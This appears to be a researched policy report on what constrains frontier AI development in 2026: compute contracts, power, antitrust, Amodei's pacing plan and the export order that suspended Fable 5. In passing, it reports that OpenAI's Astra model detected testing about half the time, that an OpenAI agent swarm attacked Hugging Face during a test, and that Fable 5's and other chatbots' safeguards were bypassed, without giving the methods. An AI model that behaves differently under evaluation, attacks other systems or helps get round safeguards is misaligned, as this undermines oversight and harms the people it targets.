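| Nscale and Lambda, which rent out Nvidia chips | +86 |
| Google-designed chips for delivery in 2028–2031 (estimate) | +125 to 150 |
| Total for the October prospectus | 782 to 807 |

These totals include commitments that are not equally binding. Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon a minimum even if it doesn't use their chips, while the xAI figure is a maximum and Anthropic can end that deal early.

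Anthropic published its own total of $895.4 billion on 2 November, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. This excludes the Google chips for 2028–2031 and the AMD deal, because neither has a fixed price, but includes roughly $250 billion of commitments beyond the deals in the table. About $213.8 billion of the total is conditional or cancellable, according to *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026) on the investor site AdValorem. A further amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* adds $150–175 billion for deals without fixed prices and reports that about half of the $900.9 billion is due by 2030.

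Anthropic owes much less in the near term, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). If its revenue stayed at the third-quarter level of about $17 billion, it would take in about $68 billion over a full year, slightly less than it owes for computing contracts alone.

### Is computing power scarce at the margin?

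Limits on customers' use, postponed training runs, or rising rents for the same chips on the same terms would be better evidence than high spending that a developer needs more chips than it has. A company can spend heavily on something without being short of it, as airlines do on fuel, which they seldom cancel flights for lack of. Contracts that run to 2045 also pay for chips that will train models nobody has designed yet.

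Anthropic rations computing power. Its prospectus describes a "compute-constrained environment" in which customers consistently want more than it can supply. It normally books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so a shortage in mid-2026 partly reflects how much demand it expected in 2025. When demand exceeded its capacity in the third quarter, it bought $5 billion of short-term computing at significantly higher prices than in its long-term contracts. That purchase and a $2 billion charge for matching donations helped turn an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss of $567 million in the third.

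Anthropic would hardly have paid that premium unless extra chips were worth a great deal to it. The premium alone is weak evidence of a shortage, since short-term capacity usually costs more even when chips are plentiful. And because Anthropic could buy more capacity, the shortage may have raised its costs more than it delayed its work. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly see Anthropic as a competitor and have been unwilling to provide all the capacity it wants, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*.

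This shortage affects revenue first. But Anthropic uses one pool of computing for all its work, so chips serving customers are unavailable for experiments. OpenAI seems to have faced a similar choice. The news aggregator gentic.news relays a report that OpenAI halted its video generator, Sora, and gave up a $1 billion investment from Disney to free chips for Spud, its next language model. If that is accurate, OpenAI thought the chips were worth more for Spud than for a product with a billion-dollar backer. However, an aggregator's summary is weak evidence for such a striking claim.

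Early 2027 will bring a cleaner test of whether Anthropic still needs more computing power. Its computing deal with xAI will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and either side can cancel with 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March. If Anthropic keeps paying, it presumably still values the extra computing at that price or more, but if it cancels without replacing the capacity, it probably has enough.

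### Money and electricity

Cash was not Anthropic's tightest limit in 2026. Mowshowitz points out that by the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion and still held about $131.7 billion. Before its listing, it expected to receive another $84.6 billion, after fees, from the share sale and a private placement.

Money could become the limit later. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver everything, compared with revenue of about $46 billion a year at the second-quarter rate. Anthropic therefore needs to keep growing fast or keep borrowing, and some of its borrowing is expensive. It can pay Broadcom part of its rent in notes that carry 9% interest, or 13% if it misses revenue conditions, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, which summarises a Fortune report.

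The same article describes a $63 billion deal in which three banks and the investment firm Blackstone will finance a new company to buy chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom has promised to cover part of the shortfall, up to about $43 billion. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, warns that such guarantees can protect each lender while concentrating risk in the wider financial system. One large default could then make lenders cautious about every developer, including those with healthy sales.

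Chips also need electricity. Anthropic warned investors that permits, legal challenges and supply problems could delay the connection of data centres to the grid, and that chips and other equipment could run short, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. In September the company reached a $3.4 billion agreement for gas-fired generators, Observer reports, citing the Financial Times. By the Millennium Challenge Corporation's tests, turning to such a costly alternative suggests that grid power is scarce. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission sees a problem too, and on 18 June 2026 it ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users.

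### When the neighbours object

Local opposition to data centres is the hardest case to classify, because it is a political limit that affects developers by delaying their access to computing power. The campaign advertisements mentioned above suggest that this opposition has some influence.

Developers already pay to reduce political risk. In February 2026 Anthropic promised to cover the full cost of the grid upgrades its data centres need, to bring new power generation online and to use less electricity when demand peaks. It had not settled how to do this for capacity it leases in existing data centres, according to IBTimes UK. These promises raise the cost of computing and would count as infrastructure spending, but Anthropic made them partly to keep the support of voters and regulators.

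The number of blocked projects is a poor measure of how much opposition slows AI, because a chip needs both a delivery and a powered building:

chips running = min(chips delivered, chips the buildings can power)

Suppose a developer expects 100,000 chips and plans ten sites that can each power 12,000, which leaves room for 20,000 more. If one county refuses a site, the other nine can still power every chip. A second refusal leaves 4,000 chips idle, and a third leaves 16,000 idle. Each refusal adds one to a count of blocked projects, but the first idles no chips and the third idles another 12,000. A statewide moratorium is more dangerous than scattered refusals because it can use up the spare capacity at once.

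Refusals also take time to have an effect. Data centres take so long to build that one a council rejects in late 2026 would mostly have trained and run the models of 2028. The developer may find another site before then, in which case the refusal would delay it by some months and perhaps raise the price it pays for electricity.

A forecaster can sort these cases by asking what would have happened without the opposition. If chips are in storage and could be used once a permit is granted, politics is the limit. If the building has its permit and power but the chips are late, the limit is chip supply. Sometimes a site lacks both the permit and the chips, and getting one would not help until it had the other.

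## The case that capability and these risks cannot be separated

Some observers argue that across all of frontier AI, legal, security and political limits arise from capability itself, so it makes little sense to ask whether capability or these risks hold developers back.

### How a better model can delay itself

According to this argument, AI development runs in a loop. A developer builds a better model, which can do a new kind of harm. The developer adds a safeguard or a government adds a rule, which causes some delay. Eventually the developer builds the next model, often with help from the last one, and the loop repeats.

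Anthropic went through most of this cycle in the first half of 2026. The security researcher Niels Provos writes in *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* (2026) that the company presented its Mythos Preview model as able to find and exploit unknown software flaws, and called for urgent action. Two months later, Amazon researchers reported a way around the safeguards on a newer model, Fable 5, and the June export order briefly took that model off the market.

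The loop can even make extra chips counterproductive. In the worked example above, release fell on day 235. Suppose more chips let the company train a stronger model and finish ten days sooner, but the model is so strong that the government review takes 60 days instead of 30:

release = max(60, 90) + 90 + max(45, 60) = 240

The extra chips have delayed the release by five days, but the company's staff have a better model ten days sooner.

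Even when capability creates these risks, forecasters can still ask whether the risks or the difficulty of improving models is what limits developers. Taller skyscrapers need more lift shafts, which take up floor space, but an architect can still work out whether better lifts or stronger steel would allow more floors. Similarly, forecasters can ask what a shorter review would have changed, even when the model's capability is the reason for the review. But because capability affects the review a model gets, the answer for one model may be wrong for the next.

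Some limits also have little to do with how capable a model is. Authors can sue a developer for copying their books to train a model, whether or not the model is dangerous, and people who object to a data centre may be worried about their electricity bills.

### When progress outruns the safeguards

The loop slows progress only if it delays something the next model needs. If a rule delays only public release, staff can still use the finished model to build its successor. Elon Musk, who runs xAI's owner SpaceX, thinks research is unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

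Developers can also get round a rule that restricts only one input. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) warns that a limit on computing power would leave them free to improve their algorithms and data. He cites an estimate that researchers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, to develop about half of the new methods behind two well-known models. Inspectors could not reliably find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a limit on computing power would still slow the final stage of research.

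Companies sometimes release a model even after a safety check finds a problem. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that outside testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether its Astra model was safe, partly because about half the time Astra detected that it was being tested. OpenAI released the model anyway. Since 2025, the company's safety framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

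### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed slowing AI development so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, during a test. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He had seen little use for a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, but he now thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

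The first step in his plan is for every frontier developer to admit outside evaluators. They would have desks, badges, company computers and nearly the same access as employees, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). They could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control, although the company could remove sensitive information. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Evaluators could check whether a developer was keeping a promise to slow down, but, as Infobae points out, admitting them does not itself slow the developer down.

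The second step is for developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on progress. The law firm Holland & Knight describes one possible form of agreement, a capability checkpoint. For example, a model that could break into software unaided above a set success rate would have to pass specified safety tests before further development or release. Developers could also agree to limit the computing power they use for training, or the use of AI to improve AI.

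The third step is to seek agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's. Possible agreements range from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. One would limit how fast AI improves itself, which Amodei compares to the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles. The newspaper objects that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

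Altman and Musk backed the call the same day, as Murphy reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (2026). Altman said OpenAI would take in evaluators too. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also supported the call. Many of their staff had asked for something similar in July, when 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed a letter that Mowshowitz discusses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

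The US and Chinese governments were less keen. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, according to the blogger Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. On 29 September Trump and six AI companies did sign an accord, whose terms Basu (2026) summed up in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

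Anthropic will slow down alone for some weeks, though nothing suggests that it would do so for a year. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company was delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It had also moved more than 100 employees from capability work to safety, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. This counts against Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's October prospectus, which was that the company would slow down only if the whole industry did.

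The same announcement, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), turned the plan into five principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit evaluators. The law would also limit the speed of self-improvement and let regulators block models whose safeguards lag behind their capabilities. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of this but doubts that current evaluators have as much access as the companies promised.

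### What a speed limit would do

The proposed speed limit is a waiting period. For 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model, a developer could not use it for research on its successors. Anthropic has started with 14 days and exempts safety research, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. A fixed wait makes little difference when each model takes a long time to build, and a great deal when AI has made building fast:

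| Days to build the next model | Total with a 14-day wait | Total with a 60-day wait | Total with a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 164 | 210 | 240 |
| 60 | 74 | 120 | 150 |
| 30 | 44 | 90 | 120 |

A 60-day wait adds 40% to a 150-day cycle but triples a 30-day one. This is true only if work on the next model starts after the wait. In practice, staff would keep working with the older model, so the effect would be smaller, perhaps much smaller at 14 days.

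If developers could do nothing useful during a 90-day wait, they could produce at most about four generations of models a year, no matter how fast they could build them. They might respond by making each generation a bigger jump in capability. A checkpoint tied to capability would deal with that better than a waiting period.

### Who gives up the chips

Safety research needs chips too, and its effect on progress depends on where they come from. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a developer that devotes 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. At that allocation, the developer's models surpass top human experts after 18 months. Taking chips for safety research from customers reduces their service without changing when the models arrive, while taking them from capability research makes the models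 arrive later.

The delay is limited because research speed in the model rises with the square root of computing power. Moving five percentage points of computing power from capability research to safety doubles the safety budget. It cuts capability research's share from 50% to 45%, which slows that research by only about 5% at first, since √(45/50) ≈ 0.95.

In Gan's main scenario, moving chips from customers to safety work cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any capability. Those probabilities follow from assumptions about the risk, so they are not forecasts. But the model shows how a developer could do much more safety work without slowing capability, which challenges the view that capability and these risks cannot be separated.

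Gan finds that when capability research already uses more than about 64% of the computing power, taking chips from it hurts customers less than taking the chips that serve them. By the figures above, at least 73% of Anthropic's spending on computing went to something other than paying customers, so the chips should come from research. The margin is small, though. Excluding free users as well lowers the figure to about 66%, and some of that already pays for safety research.

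### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

A developer that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to its rivals, so Amodei wants developers to slow down together. Agreeing to do so may be illegal under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements among competitors, such as price fixing and bare restrictions on output, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms.

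Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a pact to slow AI development as a restriction on output. If the court saw no other purpose in the pact, a safety argument would probably not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe work. Developers would be more likely to survive an antitrust challenge if they funded safety research together and each set its own timetable, but then they would not be coordinating a slowdown.

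Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, sees no need for an antitrust waiver just to talk about safety, and says OpenAI has been discussing it with Anthropic and Google for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Several antitrust experts pointed to an earlier official statement that companies may share information on cybersecurity. Neither Lehane's remarks nor that statement covers an agreement on how fast to build models.

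Amodei wants the government to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Other options include guidance from the antitrust agencies and a new exemption passed by Congress. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) includes a debate over such guidance. An existing law on joint research gives only partial protection. A rule that slowed every developer would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a pact. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes Amodei calling regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective method.

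AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, which the Trump administration called "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption, as Godoy reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (2026). Antitrust law is therefore a legal risk that keeps developers moving faster than some say they want to.

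### Who gains from the rules

The administration's suspicion has a long history in economics. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally obtain the regulations that govern them and shape them for their own benefit. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) notes that Anthropic's promise to take in evaluators is credible because it requires the company to spend money and give up secrecy, but that the rest of Amodei's plan would bind its competitors as well. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed the plan.

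Provos describes how such rules could protect the leaders. Anthropic's proposed law would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, if the developer earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. Small companies would be exempt, but a challenger would come under the law just as it became a serious threat to the leaders. Anthropic already pays for the lawyers, evaluators and safety staff that the law would require, so complying would add less to its costs than to a newcomer's.

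Provos thinks the law would also protect Anthropic's prices. GLM 5.2 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, so anyone can download its weights. A million tokens of input cost $1.40 with GLM 5.2 and $10 with Fable 5, while the same amount of output costs $4.40 with GLM 5.2 and $50 with Fable 5. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) likewise observes that the big US developers are warning of risk just as cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial advantage.

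Anthropic's spending suggests how heavily compliance could burden smaller companies. It will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, according to The American Conservative. That is $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. For a company earning $500 million a year, it would be 40% of revenue. A smaller company would presumably need a cheaper evaluation, but the cost is unlikely to fall in proportion to its revenue.

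Amodei replies that regulation should spare smaller companies that are not at the frontier, which Lawfare says he has argued repeatedly. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and says that obeying a safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that wanted only protection would probably have asked for the opposite on both points. This is decent evidence about Amodei's motives, but it doesn't answer Provos, whose main worry is the rules' effects. A rule that delays Anthropic by two months and a smaller rival by four would slow the industry and widen Anthropic's lead.

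### Does one company's delay hold back the frontier?

When the leading developer stops, the frontier stops only until somebody else catches up. If rivals keep to their schedules:

delay to the frontier = min(leader's delay, runner-up's lag)

If the leader loses ten weeks and the runner-up is four weeks behind, the next frontier model arrives four weeks late. If a company that isn't in the lead stops, the frontier may not slow at all. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

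A rule that covers every US developer can cause a longer delay, up to the length of their lead over foreign developers. Amodei says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and jhallard estimated about seven. If the lead over the best open-weight models were only four months, or about 17 weeks, and those rivals kept their pace, three six-week delays would use it up, while a 12-month lead would last through eight.

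Open-weight models also limit how long withholding a closed model is useful. Provos has already used GLM 5.2 to carry out a complete demonstration attack on QEMU, a program for running virtual machines. If the US government held back a model for a year and an equally capable open-weight model appeared after four months, the remaining eight months would cost the American developer sales without keeping the capability from anyone. Pressure to lift the restriction would presumably grow once customers could download a substitute.

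Chinese developers learn partly from American models through distillation. If American progress slowed, they would have less to copy, so the American lead would shrink more slowly than if they worked independently. But the cost of building a competitive model seems to be falling, as Ferguson noted in Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026), which would make it easier for a challenger to catch up without copying.

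The New Indian Express describes a model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, of a race between a leader and a laggard. Depending on the conditions, both prefer to pause, both race, or the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. The laggard stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting its chip supply does not have the same effect. If that holds for the United States and China, evidence about dangerous incidents might do more than export controls to make an American slowdown last. Amodei's September essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing such evidence with Beijing.

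## Can the US government stop a model's release, and for how long?

The US government can stop a model's release, at least briefly. In June 2026 it ordered a frontier model off the market, the only publicly known case so far, and customers lost access for 19 days. Two weeks after that order, OpenAI held back a model at the government's request. It is less clear whether officials could keep a model off the market for months, or how many smaller delays they cause that nobody reports.

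### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

That Thursday Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, reportedly phoned the administration about ways to get around Fable 5's safeguards, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. At 5:21 pm on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The Commerce Department uses these letters to tell one company that a named item now needs an export licence. This one required Anthropic, until further notice, to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the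 world, access to either model, according to extracts in News Times (2026). Mondaq reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

The ban covered only foreign nationals, but it included those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, since a US payment card or internet address doesn't show whether its owner is a citizen. Many people also use a model through their employer's software, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that this could also break the ban. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for every customer but kept selling its older ones.

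On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. It allowed approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
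|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | Trusted partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| 1 July | The public | Approved US organisations, with others to follow |

After the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government to restore access for its other Mythos 5 partners, American and foreign, so some of them may have waited longer than 19 days.

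### What Anthropic agreed to

To get Fable 5 back, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous requests. In over 99% of cases, it stops the technique that Amazon's researchers had reported. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming and passes them to an older model, so Fable 5 came back a little less useful.

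Anthropic also made four promises to the government. It would give officials more early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would tell them quickly about serious ways to bypass its safeguards. It would create teams for joint research and set aside a "significant compute allocation" for government testing. It would also help write a voluntary security standard for the industry.

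Lutnick's second letter mentioned a further commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that he did not elaborate. If "releases" means that officials now have a say in when Anthropic launches a model, this was the most important term.

It is hard to tell how much of this Anthropic promised because of the order. The company had already worked with government testers for nearly two years, and it says the promises combine that work with new proposals. Providing the promised computing power could slow its research slightly, but Anthropic did not publish the amount.

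### Security concern or political leverage?

The administration says Fable 5 was dangerous. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He declined to confirm or deny that Jassy had called. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in an October interview that Anthropic had refused to pull back a model after the government learned of a way round its safeguards, and that the company was under export controls within two hours (summarised in Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

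Anthropic gave a different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same evening. The company wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem and believed the order was a misunderstanding. The statement did not mention an earlier request to withdraw the model. Anthropic later reported that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

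If those tests are right, the order removed hardly any of the specific danger that Amazon had reported. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with safeguards, so officials could still reasonably have worried that somebody who got past one safeguard might soon get past the rest, and they could not rule that out in the few hours they had to decide. But this worry does not explain why the trusted partners also lost Mythos 5, which they were using to repair software.

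The rival explanation is that the government wanted power over Anthropic. The two were already disputing the Pentagon's use of Claude, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes speculation that officials had singled the company out. Lutnick's explanation for lifting the controls did little to end that speculation. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that the government had spent two weeks making sure Fable 5 had "alignment" with US interests, which sounds broader than fixing a flaw in a filter.

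Other developers' safeguards fail too. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office got past the protections of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, each in less than 12 hours, and assembled largely viable plans for a bombing and an attack on the electricity grid, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. No export order against the other three developers has become public. The comparison is imperfect, because the investigators weren't looking for software flaws and their report came out only in November. Still, getting past a model's safeguards is evidently not enough by itself to bring an order.

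The government more likely issued the order for security reasons than to gain leverage over AI companies. If it had mainly wanted to punish Anthropic, it would have had little reason to relent after 18 days, and it also held back OpenAI's next model. But officials seem to have used the precedent as leverage since then. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process. Michael said yes when asked whether export controls were a proper way to keep AI companies in line.

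### How export law reaches a model on a server

Nobody ships a hosted model anywhere. It stays in a data centre, and a user sends it a question and gets back an answer. To treat this as an export, the government needs four things to be true:

1. The model, or what it produces, is "technology" in the sense of export law.
2. Using it over the internet counts as a "release" of that technology.
3. The release goes to a foreign country or a foreign person.
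4. The law gives the Commerce Department a ground for requiring a licence.

The law covers foreign employees through a rule on "deemed exports". If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. For example, if a Canadian engineer in San Francisco opens a file containing a model's controlled weights, that counts as an export to Canada. US citizens and permanent residents are not considered foreign persons.

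The rule fits that engineer fairly well, because the weights are most of what somebody needs to run the model. It fits much less well when a Canadian lawyer asks Fable 5 to check a contract, because, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, such a user never sees the weights, the design or the source code. The Commerce Department wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. According to Mayer Brown, the department also said in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software in the cloud is not an export. Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department doesn't have that power yet.

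The government could respond that a foreign company that distils a model gains access to part of the technology through the model's answers. Harvard Law Review counters by analogy that the deemed-export rule doesn't cover the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes, with great effort, reconstruct the source code from it.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has another theory, that a single answer from a model could be controlled technology if somebody needs it to build a controlled item. This avoids the argument over what counts as a release, because an answer clearly reaches the user. But Lutnick's letter restricted two whole models and named no item that their answers would help anyone build.

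The grounds for requiring a licence are also disputed. Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, but the ban also applied to users elsewhere, such as a hospital in France. He also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. In a letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether the department had first completed the consultation and public notice that this law requires. An exception for software that is already widely available might also cover a model on public sale.

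No court has answered these questions. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside, arguing in part that it went beyond the department's legal powers. The department lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the court with nothing to decide.

Anthropic did not sue. It had an obvious reason to negotiate, since its best product would have stayed off the market during a court case. The order's legal weakness therefore did not visibly shorten this stoppage, but it would matter more in a long one. If the government tried to keep a model off the market for six months, the developer would have much more to gain from suing and enough time to get a judge to suspend the order.

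### Up to 30 days, and then the partners

On 2 June, ten days before the order, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a gentler process (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Officials design a secret test of how well models can attack computer systems, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days and help it choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early.

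These provisions are voluntary, and the order bars using them to create a mandatory licence for releasing a model. The White House also said it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models", according to PBS.

Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, though press accounts often describe them as coming before public release. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model before the public gets it.

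The worked example shows why this could matter. Training ends on day 190, and the company then needs 45 days for its own tests. If the government's access runs alongside those tests, and p is the number of days for which only the partners have the model:

public release = 190 + max(45, government access) + p

| Government access (days) | Partners only (days) | Public release | Delay (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
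| 14 | 0 | Day 235 | 0 |
| 30 | 0 | Day 235 | 0 |
| 90 | 0 | Day 280 | 45 |
| 30 | 12 | Day 247 | 12 |

A May draft of the order allowed up to 90 days of access, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). If a developer needs 45 days for its own testing anyway, 14 or 30 days of government access during that time would add no delay, but 90 days would add about six weeks. For a developer that has cut its own tests to two weeks, any access beyond 14 days would delay release.

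### GPT-5.6 and the case for calling it licensing

The 12 days in the last row of the table refer to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On 26 June, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman wrote on X that the company had planned an open launch that day but changed its plan at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

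Altman's description of the original plan is unusually good evidence of what would have happened otherwise. The public waited at least 12 days longer than OpenAI intended. OpenAI accepted this as the best route to wider access, but said it did not think such a process should become the "long-term default" (RANE, 2026).

Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government decides which models need attention, who gets them early and when the public can have them. He says no single step amounts to a licence, but together they do. The process is formally voluntary, but OpenAI had just watched the government pull a competitor's model in an evening.

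Some on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of OpenAI's limited release, argues that the executive order created an involuntary approval system from the start and that the two cases prove it.

Conner's description fits GPT-5.6 well, since OpenAI wanted to launch, waited and launched more widely after officials agreed. But unlike an ordinary licensing system, this arrangement has no published criteria, deadline or right of appeal, and a developer that released a covered model without telling officials would break no known rule, though they might send it a letter the same day.

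Calling the process voluntary also helps protect it from legal challenge, because a company that agrees to a request has no order to contest. A compulsory permit system would be much easier to challenge. Another article in Just Security argues that such a system would need a law behind it, and that courts would quickly block it without one. A company can sue over an order even when the government keeps its reasons secret, as Legion did within 11 days of the June order. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, overstates the obstacle when it argues that companies cannot turn to the courts at all when the reasons are secret.

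### Rules that outsiders can't read

The administration finished the framework for this process at the start of August and decided not to publish it. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), it should cover how officials protect a developer's secrets while they have its model, and which partners get early access. The executive order also keeps secret the threshold at which a model becomes covered. Fortune (2026) reported in August that companies at a White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, but much of the industry did not know what was in it. A small developer could therefore be working on a covered model without knowing it. Outsiders also can't tell whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

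The non-profit group Protect Democracy sued for the documents on 1 September, as its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, but it had to list them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list, which includes a seven-page framework dated 31 July. Another 28 records are messages sent to AI developers between 25 June and 17 September, naming the partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The government drew these partners from confidential customer lists it had received.

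The process was therefore in regular use by the summer. The first message is dated the day before OpenAI's limited release and the partial return of Mythos 5. But the list doesn't show how many models the 28 messages concern, or whether any developer had to wait longer than it wanted to.

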